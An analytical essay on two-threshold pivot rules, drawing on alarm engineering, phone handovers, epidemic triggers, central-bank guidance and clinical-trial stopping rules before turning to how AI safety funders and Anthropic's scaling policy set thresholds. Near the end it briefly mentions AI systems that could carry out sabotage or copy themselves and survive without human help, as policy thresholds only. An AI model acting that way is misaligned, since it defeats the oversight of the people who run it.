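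A farmer who ignored the value of waiting would have closed the project after 0.4 periods on average. The best policy, adjusted for each farmer's attitude to risk, was to close it after 4.4 periods, but the farmers waited 6.2. They closed it too late 52% of the time, too early 22% of the time, and in the right period 26% of the time. They played 20 rounds but didn't see what they had earned in each round, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have learned to close sooner. *Holding on for too long?*, by Sandri, Schade and colleagues, reports a similar earlier experiment in which entrepreneurs and other people also held on longer than the theory recommends.

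More risk-averse farmers left earlier, which explains some of the variation. But *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, a thesis based on an online experiment with 422 adults, disputes the usual view that optimism and attitudes to risk explain when people close a failing business.

Musshoff and colleagues also simulated farmers who closed the project after two losses in a row. This rule, a persistence condition, missed the best closing time by about as much as the real farmers did. Writing a rule down doesn't improve a decision if nobody has checked whether the rule suits the problem.

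In Dixit's model of a firm, people who enter too early and leave too late have set both thresholds too low, though the gap between them could still be the right width. But a pivot means leaving one strategy and entering another at once. Reluctance to leave would delay the pivot and eagerness to enter would hasten it. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger, because each tested only entry or only exit.

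The closest laboratory test of a two-threshold rule is Magnani, Gorry and Oprea's *Time and State Dependence in an Ss Decision Experiment*. A quantity drifted at random, people earned less the further it moved from its best level, and they could pay a fixed cost to return it to that level. This is the menu-cost problem, in which the best policy is to do nothing until the quantity leaves a range. On average, people acted very close to the edges of that range, but their thresholds varied, and their decisions also depended on how much time had passed. An organization whose average threshold is right can still change strategy on a 55% forecast one year and ignore a 75% forecast the next, and a written rule would prevent that.

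People also misjudge how much evidence to gather. In Descamps, Massoni and Page (2025), *Learning to hesitate*, participants could choose between options at once or wait and learn more about them. They gathered too much information when they needed little and too little when they needed a lot. According to a working paper on the same research (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), these mistakes cost participants 10% to 25% of what they could have earned, although they tended to improve with time. As with system neglect, participants adjusted in the right direction when the situation changed, but not far enough.

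### From volunteers to boards

Much of this evidence comes from students playing for about ten dollars, but the farmers, 80% of whom managed farms, also made large errors. Farmers with more education came no closer to the best closing time.

A more serious difference is that participants in experiments can practice. The investors in Oprea and colleagues' experiment came close to the best threshold only after about 60 rounds. An organization that faced a possible pivot every three years would need 180 years to get that much practice. Participants' early rounds are therefore a better guide to how a board would perform than their later ones.

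Unlike the volunteers, a board can also take months over a decision, hire a statistician, and ask several people to estimate the probability independently. Someone who misjudges a run of colored balls in a few seconds might get it right with a spreadsheet. But the calculation requires figures for how noisy the signal is and how often things change. Massey and Wu gave their participants both numbers, whereas an AI safety organization would have to guess them.

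Unlike participants in the colored-ball experiments, boards and funders also stand to gain or lose from the change itself. Massey and Wu expect someone who benefits from the old situation to recognize a change more slowly than someone who would gain from the new one. The director of a four-year training program and the head of a team that tests next year's models could therefore read the same forecast in opposite ways.

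These results support writing down the assumed noise, the assumed rate of change and the thresholds before the news arrives, because people neglect the first two even when told the exact numbers. They are weaker evidence that a written rule would work, because the experiments compared unaided people with a calculated ideal, while people in an organization would apply a rule they had drafted themselves and could overrule at any meeting.

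## Threshold rules in use: alarms, mobile networks, epidemics, interest rates and clinical trials

Engineers and officials have used written threshold rules for decades, so there is evidence of how such rules work in practice. A machine may apply its rule thousands of times a day, while a government or central bank may apply one only once, and the people who wrote it can decide to ignore it.

### Alarms in factories and hospitals

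In a factory control room, an alarm sounds when a pressure, temperature or other reading passes a limit. If the reading hovers near the limit, the alarm chatters, switching on and off repeatedly. Wang and Chen report in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* that chattering severely degrades alarm systems. Operators who have repeatedly silenced an alarm may ignore it when the problem is real.

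The standard fix is a gap, which alarm engineers call a deadband. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as operators of a chemical plant, uses 22 alarms with deadbands. Hexagon's *Fixing chattering and fleeting alarms* suggests starting with a deadband of 5% for flow and level, 2% for pressure and 1% for temperature, then adjusting by trial and error. It also reports that almost every plant has hundreds of sensors with the deadband still set to zero. Hexagon is a vendor with an interest in finding such faults, but if it is right, many plants don't use a fix that their software already includes.

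The other common fix is a delay timer, which is a persistence condition. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes one for detecting slugs, which are plugs of liquid that surge through a pipeline. A counter goes up by one with each reading that indicates a slug and resets to zero at the first that doesn't. For readings taken every five minutes, the paper suggests raising an alert after two to four slug readings in a row.

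Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of indicating a slug that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, and that the errors are independent. Alerting after a single reading gives a false alarm every 50 minutes on average and catches a real slug in about 6 minutes. Requiring three in a row gives a false alarm only every 3.9 days, but takes about 24 minutes to catch a real slug. If the errors come in clusters, as they would from a faulty sensor, the timer gives much less protection against false alarms. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculate such delays for gaps and timers, and propose a procedure for balancing them against false alarms and missed alarms.

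A timer can also delay when an alarm turns off. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* demonstrates an off-delay that removes ten false alarms but leaves the first one on. If a real problem then begins, the operator may not react because the alarm is already on. The article recommends trying to fix the cause first, for example by repairing the instrument. Correcting a forecast before widening the gap follows the same principle.

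Hospitals have published more figures on alarms than factories have. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of monitoring data from 3,430 patients to project how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would set off per day under different alarm settings.

| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit at 81% oxygen saturation | Limit at 85% | Limit at 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
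| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Doubling the alarm delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of alarms when the oxygen limit is 85%. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of alarms, but the review *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) warns that a lower limit may lead to more episodes of dangerously low oxygen.

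The same review shows how much the best delay depends on the ward. In one intensive-care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit that recorded 316,688 alarms in a year, a 5-second delay would have cut alarms by 49%.

The best remedy also depends on the type of alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an extra 10-second delay would remove 55% of alarms for a slow heartbeat but only 11% of those for low blood pressure. Slightly lower limits would remove 8% of the heartbeat alarms and 68% of the blood-pressure alarms. Apparently the slow heartbeats were brief and the low blood-pressure readings were only just below the limit, so a persistence condition suits the heartbeat alarms and a lower threshold suits the blood-pressure alarms.

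The paper calls these reductions hypothetical maximums, because the data can't show which patients would have gotten worse, and it describes the safety of the new limits as debatable. Most of the hospital figures call for the same caution, because they measure the alarms a setting would remove, which are easy to count, and not the emergencies staff would notice late.

In *OperAItor*, an alarm gives the operator information but doesn't determine what to do. An alarm's threshold is a *trigger for review*, since crossing it only makes somebody look, unlike a thermostat's threshold, which is a *trigger for action* because crossing it starts the furnace. One reason to leave the decision to an operator is that a single broken pump can set off several alarms at once, just as a single model release can move several AI forecasts.

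### Mobile phones moving between cells

A mobile network consists of cells, each served by its own antenna, and a *handover* moves a phone from one cell to another. *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the usual rule. When the new cell's signal is stronger than the current one's by a set margin, the phone starts a timer called the *time-to-trigger*. If the new cell is still ahead when the timer ends, the phone switches to it.

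Mobile networks combine a two-threshold rule with a persistence condition when moving a phone between cells. The thresholds are set in decibels, a unit of relative signal strength. With a margin of 3 decibels, the phone moves to a new cell when that cell's signal is 3 decibels stronger than the old cell's, and moves back only when it is 3 decibels weaker, so the thresholds are 6 decibels apart.

Without these protections, a phone on the border between two cells could bounce between them, which engineers call a *ping-pong*. *Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a handover as a ping-pong if the phone returns to its old cell within a set time, such as one second. A small margin or a short timer causes more ping-pongs, while a larger margin or longer timer delays handovers and makes dropped connections more likely. *A Deep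 Q-Network based power control mechanism* (2025) explains that the connection can drop because the old cell's signal fails while the timer is still running.

Suppose the margin is 3 decibels, the timer lasts half a second, and the connection fails once the new cell is 6 decibels stronger than the old one. For someone walking, the difference might grow by 1 decibel a second, so the phone switches safely at 3.5 decibels. For a car turning a corner, it might grow by 10 decibels a second. The difference would then reach 8 decibels by the time the timer ended, so the connection would already have failed. An organization that waits for three quarterly forecasts of short timelines before it pivots has the same problem if AI progress suddenly speeds up.

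*Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (2025) measured how often handovers up to 5G ping-ponged on three commercial networks. The rate was 10% at T-Mobile and 18% at AT&T, which uses very short timers. Verizon's rate was only slightly below AT&T's, even though Verizon's main settings have longer timers than T-Mobile's. The paper attributes this to Verizon's weaker 5G signal. Among settings with the same timer, requiring a stronger 5G signal reduced ping-pongs only at AT&T, so the paper concludes that the timer matters much more than the required signal level.

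This ranking may not carry over to AI forecasts. Radio signals often fade for a fraction of a second, which a timer can filter out, but a flawed benchmark can distort forecasts for a year. The comparison between Verizon and T-Mobile is more relevant, because it suggests that a rule that reacts slowly can't make up for a poor signal.

### Epidemic controls: a simulated rule and a real one

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (March 2020), Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London simulated a two-threshold rule for Covid-19 in Britain. They assumed that the government would impose social distancing and close schools and universities whenever new intensive-care cases passed one level, and lift these measures when cases fell below a lower level. Sick people and their households would isolate throughout. In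 the main illustration, the measures started at 100 intensive-care cases a week, stopped at 50, and were in force about two-thirds of the time.

The table shows simulated deaths over two years, assuming each infected person would infect 2.4 others without controls. An uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in the simulation.

| Measures on (cases a week) | Off at 25% of that level | Off at 50% | Off at 75% |
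|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 |

The on threshold mattered far more than the off threshold. Raising the on threshold from 100 to 400 tripled deaths, while tripling the off threshold raised them by less than a third. A lower off threshold made each closure longer but didn't change the total share of time under restrictions, so the country would have had fewer closures. Widening the gap between the thresholds had this benefit because longer closures push infections lower, and infections then take longer to return. A small organization can't expect the same benefit, since its work has little effect on when advanced AI arrives.

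Ferguson and colleagues estimated that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases, which is why the on threshold mattered so much. If cases double every five days, 100 a week becomes about 700 after two weeks and 1,800 after three. Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency, but the team concluded that the government would have to act before cases passed 200 a week. Similarly, a pivot that takes a year needs a threshold that is reached well before the new work becomes urgent.

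The rule also worked without anyone knowing in advance how infectious the virus was, because a more infectious virus would keep the measures on for longer. With thresholds of 100 and 25, the measures were in force 61% of the time if each infected person would infect 2.0 others, and 84% of the time if the number was 2.6. Ferguson and colleagues therefore considered such triggers more robust than measures with a fixed duration.

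These results all come from a simulation, and Britain never used the rule. The model assumes that the government acts as soon as cases cross a threshold, and that the public complies as well with the fifth closure as with the first.

Germany put an automatic rule into law in April 2021. Federal and state leaders had agreed on an "emergency brake" in early 2021, but the states applied it inconsistently, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the German parliament's research service. Parliament therefore passed a law that took effect in each district without any further decision by the state.

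The rule used the number of new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days. If a district's number was above 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began two days later (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act*, 2021). They included a night curfew, limits on private meetings and the closure of gyms, theaters and many shops. The restrictions ended two days after the number had been below 100 for five consecutive working days.

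The rule had no gap, because 100 was both the on and the off threshold. The seven-day total, which smooths out daily variation, and the two persistence conditions protected it against chattering. A district that alternated daily between 98 and 103 would have met neither condition and kept its existing rules, but one that alternated weekly between 103 and 97 would have kept switching. The five days required to lift restrictions counted only after the restrictions had begun, so restrictions also lasted at least about a week.

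The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung* (2021), the original bill, justified the threshold of 100 by arguing that existing measures, which began at 50, had failed if infections doubled anyway. The health ministry added that above 100, local health offices could no longer trace the contacts of infected people. The threshold for closing schools was less firmly grounded. The bill would have closed them at 200, but the law that passed eight days later closed them at 165.

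Infections did fall, and by mid-May the national incidence rate was 96.5, below 100 for the first time since 20 March, according to Carter's *COVID-19 incidence rate sinks below 100 for first time since March*. Around that time, The Local counted 103 of Germany's 412 districts below 100, up from 57 a week earlier.

It is less clear how much of this the brake caused. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) found that infections fell steeply in all 16 states after the brake began on 24 April. But growth had started to slow about three weeks earlier, around the Easter holidays. Growth slowed more in states that already had strict limits on contacts, and Hamburg, which had imposed a curfew three weeks before the brake, showed no significant further change. This suggests that the restrictions themselves worked. Vaccination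 and changes in testing also affected the numbers, but the decline was clear even in age groups with few vaccinations.

The study compared whole states, so it can't show whether districts just above 100 did better than districts just below it, which would be a better test of the threshold. The law also expired on 30 June, after less than ten weeks. Infections were falling for most of that time, so there was little chance to see whether the persistence conditions would prevent repeated switching.

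In *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*, a motion by the far-right opposition party AfD, Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues (2021) objected that the law tied severe restrictions to a single indicator and left the states no choice of suitable measures. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the curfews and contact limits in November 2021. Still, the objection shows the drawback of an automatic rule, which is that nobody can respond when the indicator is misleading.

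### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England's main interest rate had been at 0.5% for more than four years, and unemployment was 7.8%. The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set the rate, wanted to assure businesses that it wouldn't raise rates as soon as the economy improved. The Bank of England (2013) therefore announced that the committee intended to keep the rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Any of three escape clauses, or "knockouts", would cancel this guidance:

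- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation in 18 to 24 months would be 2.5% or higher, against a target of 2%.
- The public and financial markets no longer expected inflation to stay close to the target in the medium term.
- A separate committee, responsible for financial stability, judged that low rates were a serious threat that regulators couldn't contain by other means.

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) called 7% unemployment a "threshold", not a "trigger". When unemployment reached 7%, the committee would reconsider the interest rate but wouldn't necessarily raise it. A knockout would also only lead the committee to reconsider. Each member could judge whether inflation had set off a knockout, even if the majority disagreed.

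The committee chose that level because the Bank's staff estimated that unemployment could fall to about 6.5% before it began to push up inflation, and the committee wanted to reconsider before then. It chose unemployment as the measure because the figures are fairly stable, rarely need large revisions and are easy to understand.

The forecast was badly wrong. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) gave even odds that unemployment would reach 7% within its forecast period, which ran into 2016. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that by November the committee saw a two in five chance of reaching 7% by the end of 2014. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, six months after the announcement, according to the Bank of England (2014).

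The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) explains that almost half a million more people had found work since August, but output per worker had barely grown. The committee had chosen unemployment as a measure of spare capacity, or how much more the economy could produce without raising inflation. It judged that the economy could still produce 1% to 1.5% more, partly because many employees wanted longer hours. The staff had also lowered their estimate of sustainable unemployment to between 6% and 6.5%. Inflation had fallen to 2%.

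The committee therefore left the rate alone and replaced the guidance with a version that had no single number. The committee now said that rates would eventually rise, but only gradually, depending on the strength of the recovery, productivity growth and the pressure on costs and prices. The rate didn't go above 0.5% until August 2018.

If 7% had been a trigger for action, the Bank would have raised rates in early 2014 even though its committee saw no need to. The signal had crossed the threshold but no longer meant what the committee had assumed when writing the rule. AI forecasts could mislead an organization in the same way. Models might reach a benchmark score years early because developers had trained them on similar questions, while their usefulness in real research had hardly changed.

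The Federal Reserve had a similar experience. It had tied its guidance to 6.5% unemployment, but by early 2014 it expected to keep rates very low until well after unemployment had fallen below that level.

One weakness of a threshold for review is that other people may treat it as a promise to act. The Bank of England's *Minutes November 2013* (2013) report that most economists in a Reuters survey expected a rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. By January they expected unemployment to reach 7% sooner, but had not brought forward their forecast for the first rate rise, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014). They had apparently begun to accept that reaching the threshold would not automatically lead to a rate rise.

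Market interest rates rose after the announcement, which was meant to keep them down. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* (2013) mainly attribute the rise to good economic news and rising American rates, but add that investors may have expected a lower threshold or weaker knockouts.

Surveys suggest that the guidance worked better on businesses than on households. Nearly half of the companies in two surveys said it had led them to expect low rates for longer, compared with 23% of households. Only about a fifth of households could pick out the guidance from a list. If an AI safety organization published a review threshold, its staff and grant recipients might likewise start looking for other jobs or funding before the board made a decision.

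### Stopping a clinical trial early

Large clinical trials often combine a written rule with a committee's judgment. A *data monitoring committee*, independent of the researchers, examines the results several times during the trial and can recommend stopping it. If the new treatment is clearly better, stopping early lets the other patients have it sooner.

Testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests it five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one positive result is 14%. Group-sequential boundaries, which are related to Wald's sequential test, keep the total at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than the usual test does. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and loosens later. With five looks, the trial can stop at the first only if a difference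 that large would occur by chance about 5 times in a million. At the last look, the limit is 4 times in 100.

The boundary is advice, which the committee weighs alongside side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials. A British leukemia trial called AML12, described by Keith Wheatley and David Clayton in 2003, shows why this discretion is useful. Early results showed a survival benefit from a fifth course of chemotherapy, but the monitoring committee thought the benefit too large to be plausible and recommended continuing the trial. The benefit disappeared as more patients joined.

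In a hormone therapy trial in the US Women's Health Initiative, the committee followed the boundary and recommended stopping in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Breast cancers had passed the boundary for harm, and an index combining several diseases also showed more harm than benefit. Requiring support from a second, broader measure reduces the risk of acting on one misleading indicator.

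If the committee continues the trial after the results cross the boundary for benefit, the risk of approving a useless treatment doesn't rise, although patients may wait longer for a good one. If the committee stops the trial and declares success before the results reach the boundary, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Similarly, a board that could postpone a pivot, but not pivot before the forecast reached the threshold, would keep its false alarms under control but have a longer detection delay.

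Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a treatment works, and a full-length trial would have an 85% chance of showing it. With one interim analysis at the halfway point and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a quarter of such trials would stop early. A trial would stop only if the measured effect was at least 32% larger than the true one, and among the trials that stopped, the measured effect would be 60% larger on average.

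In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. So if a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut them by 43% in the trials that stopped early. The large differences occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

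This comparison probably overstates the problem. When the luckiest trials stop early, the ones that continue have worse luck than average. In the example with one look, the trials that continued would underestimate the effect by 10%, and the average over all trials would be only 7% too high. The exaggeration is therefore serious for someone who reads a single trial that stopped early, but much smaller for someone who combines all the trials.

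A pivot rule based on raw evidence would have the same bias, so an organization should plan for somewhat slower AI progress than the estimate that triggered its pivot. This correction is unnecessary if the estimate is a calibrated forecast.

### Learning from thousands of events or from one

The oxygen settings in the hospital table are based on a large amount of data. With a limit of 85% and a delay of 20 seconds, the patients would have set off about 19,000 alarms, so an engineer can measure the effect of adding five seconds to the delay quite precisely. A network operator can likewise try a new timer in one city and count the ping-pong handovers a week later.

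An organization that pivots every three years would have made five pivots after 15 years. If two of them turned out to be false alarms, the underlying rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Even the German brake, which 412 districts ran at once, provided far less evidence than 412 independent cases would have, because all the districts were in the same wave of infection.

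In clinical trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so statisticians can calculate how often results would cross a boundary by chance alone, even if they have never observed a false alarm. They cannot do this for AI forecasts, because nobody assigns the world at random to fast or slow AI progress.

The remaining options are to simulate the rule, as the Imperial College team did, or to study similar organizations. The Bank of England reviewed other central banks' experience before it announced its own guidance. Neither method protected the Bank from a forecast that was wrong by about two years. The error did less damage because reaching the threshold committed the Bank only to a review.

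### When the threshold should decide and when people should

Germany and the Bank of England seem to support opposite conclusions about whether threshold rules should be automatic. Germany made its rule automatic because state governments had used their discretion to avoid unpopular restrictions. The Bank kept its discretion and avoided a rate rise that its committee considered a mistake.

The difference is partly explained by how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. In a growing epidemic, a few weeks of debate can multiply infections several times over, while a district could lift mistaken restrictions after about a week. The Bank could decide again every month, so a short delay did little harm. The signals also differed. A count of new infections depends on how many people get tested, but it is a much closer measure of what the German government cared about than unemployment was of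 spare capacity.

A trigger for action therefore suits decisions in which delay does serious harm, mistakes are easy to reverse and the signal is unlikely to change its meaning. When an AI safety organization pivots, mistakes are usually hard to reverse and the signal may well change its meaning, which favors a trigger for review. If timelines are very short, delay may do serious harm, because a long review could use up much of the time that remains.

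A review can also become an excuse for doing nothing. The farmers in the disinvestment experiment held on to a failing project even though they had nobody else to persuade, and a board would also have to face the staff whose program it closed. Together the five cases suggest a remedy, though none of them tested one. The rule could require the board to meet within a month of a threshold crossing and to decide by a fixed date. The pivot would go ahead unless the board voted against it and recorded its reasons.

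The board could also write its own knockouts in advance, such as a major change in the benchmark behind the forecast. Someone outside the affected programs could judge whether a knockout had occurred, as the financial stability committee did for the Bank. A board that overruled the threshold would have to say which assumption had failed, and its members could check a year later whether that judgment was right.

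## How AI safety organizations and funders have changed strategy so far

Some AI safety organizations and funders have changed strategy because they came to expect advanced AI sooner. They publicly explained their decisions and reasons, but said much less about what would make them change back. AI companies have written more formal triggers, but these govern the safeguards on their models, not the company's main strategy.

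### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but also produced material on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. In March 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive work.

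80,000 Hours pivoted only partially. It kept its old articles and podcasts online and went on listing some jobs outside AI on its job board, since this took little effort away from the new priority. New articles on topics unrelated to AGI would have taken more staff time, so it told readers not to expect any for the foreseeable future. Keeping the old material makes it easier to return to those topics, but staff expertise and the old audience will be harder to recover the longer the organization stays away.

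In the original version of the announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 "plausible". It cited the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to scaling up AI, the views of insiders at AI companies, and an incoming staff member's review of the arguments for and against short timelines. It didn't give a probability or say how high the probability would have to be to justify the pivot.

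It did say that it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI or its own impact, and to revisit its priorities after 2025. A high threshold for going back is half of a two-threshold rule, but applying it requires knowing what the organization is measuring and how high the threshold is.

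One reader asked 80,000 Hours to make a more specific commitment by promising to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum per year, or if progress slowed enough that models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader wanted to reassure people who work on other causes that the emergency wouldn't become permanent.

Both conditions would be slow to respond to longer timelines. The benchmark condition couldn't take effect until 2030, nearly five years after the pivot, however much forecasts lengthened before then. Investment can fall sooner, but it depends on what investors expect to earn, and ordinary commercial uses of AI could keep it high even if AGI were decades away. A threshold on the forecasts themselves would have matched the stated reason for the pivot more closely.

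80,000 Hours says on its May 2026 strategy page that its strategy would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing global problem. The page doesn't specify what evidence would change that view, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any list of warning signs.

By then, 80,000 Hours had moved its own forecast toward longer timelines without changing its strategy. Through January 2026, its announcement referred to AGI by 2030. It then changed this to AGI within the next decade and explained in a footnote that it now considered 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

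A two-threshold rule would also have led 80,000 Hours to keep its strategy if the forecast timeline had lengthened without reaching the lower threshold. Inertia would have had the same result, and without a published threshold outsiders can't tell which one explains the decision. 80,000 Hours still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but "plausible" could mean a 15% chance or a 45% chance. Staying may well have been the right decision, because someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s still has good reason to steer people toward AI careers now.

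The pivot also caused problems for people who had no part in the decision. 80,000 Hours had been a common way into effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a forum post, criticizes the lack of public consultation or warning and raises the concern that other large organizations could pivot just as quickly. In the discussion below the announcement, a new staff member replied to another critic that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the subject for more than a year. The change had apparently developed slowly inside the organization, and a published pivot rule would have given outsiders some of the same notice.

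### Coefficient Giving adds a team and spends faster

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the largest funders of AI safety, responded to shorter timelines by adding a team instead of moving everyone to short-timeline work. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Claire Zabel started the team in 2025 to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI, which would change society profoundly, arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across timelines. According to her staff profile, *Claire Zabel*, the new team also carries out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives that soon.

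Spending has grown much faster than the number of teams. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The head of this grantmaking gave shorter timelines as one reason for the urgency. They attributed the change in their own forecast to rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI agents that write software, their own daily use of AI, and AI companies' revenue growth. But they also expected new donors to give large sums, and wanted organizations to be large enough to use the money well. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, which short AI timelines can hardly explain. Timelines therefore account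 for only part of the sixfold increase.

Coefficient Giving also changed how its staff find projects. In January 2026 it closed an open call for proposals on AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. According to the closing notice in its *Request for Proposals*, staff would spend more time looking for important gaps and filling them. The notice doesn't mention timelines, but a grantmaker wrote in a recruiting post that spring that as timelines shortened, the team had shifted toward designing new organizations and finding founders for them. The grantmaker explained that this work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so the team closed the call to free up time.

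This decision is easier to reverse than the one at 80,000 Hours, because Coefficient Giving could open more calls on AI governance without rebuilding anything. It expects to do so but hasn't set a date. Large grants are harder to undo. Coefficient Giving has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Such grants work somewhat like a minimum stay, because recipients hire people and make plans based on them.

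Coefficient Giving has said that it aims to keep growing for as long as it finds opportunities worth funding. That condition depends on the supply of good projects, not on timelines. The funder may have less need for a timeline condition than 80,000 Hours does, because it considers most of its work worth doing even if timelines are long. It can also move money between teams gradually, whereas a two-threshold rule is for all-or-nothing choices.

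### If-then commitments at AI companies

The closest existing thing to a formal pivot rule is an *if-then commitment*, under which a company must apply stated safeguards if its AI model reaches a stated level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on this idea in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

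Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's early policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

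In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its models had crossed the threshold for requiring them. The safeguards mainly protect against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

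Acting on weak evidence made sense here because a false alarm would have done little harm. Anthropic could add the safeguards without any other company's help and at what it considered a reasonable cost. A mistaken change of strategy would do far more harm. However, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and few people were convinced by evidence so ambiguous that Anthropic could say only "we can't rule it out."

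Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, has four thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarizes the company's own plans.

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... |
|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | keep the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model |
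| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | extend these protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response |
| plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | publish regular reports on the systems' abilities and behavior, and on how it monitors them |
| automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI | pursue much stronger security, log and analyze all critical AI development, test its models' behavior systematically, and get outside review of its risk reports |

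The industry recommendations are stricter. At the last threshold, for example, developers should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

Anthropic's policy sets no lower threshold for removing the weapons safeguards, which the company promises to maintain or improve. This is reasonable because new models are usually more capable than old ones, so a lower threshold would rarely matter.

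Anthropic has set conditions for ending a delay to AI development. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Unlike a Schmitt trigger, this rule uses different signals to start and end a delay. Capability starts it, and either better safety or a competitor's progress can end it.

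### When the rule changes instead of the switch

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. Some revisions changed only procedures, but others moved or removed thresholds.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Reaching this threshold would now lead to more testing and faster preparation. In alarm terms, the threshold changed from a trigger for action to a trigger for review. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

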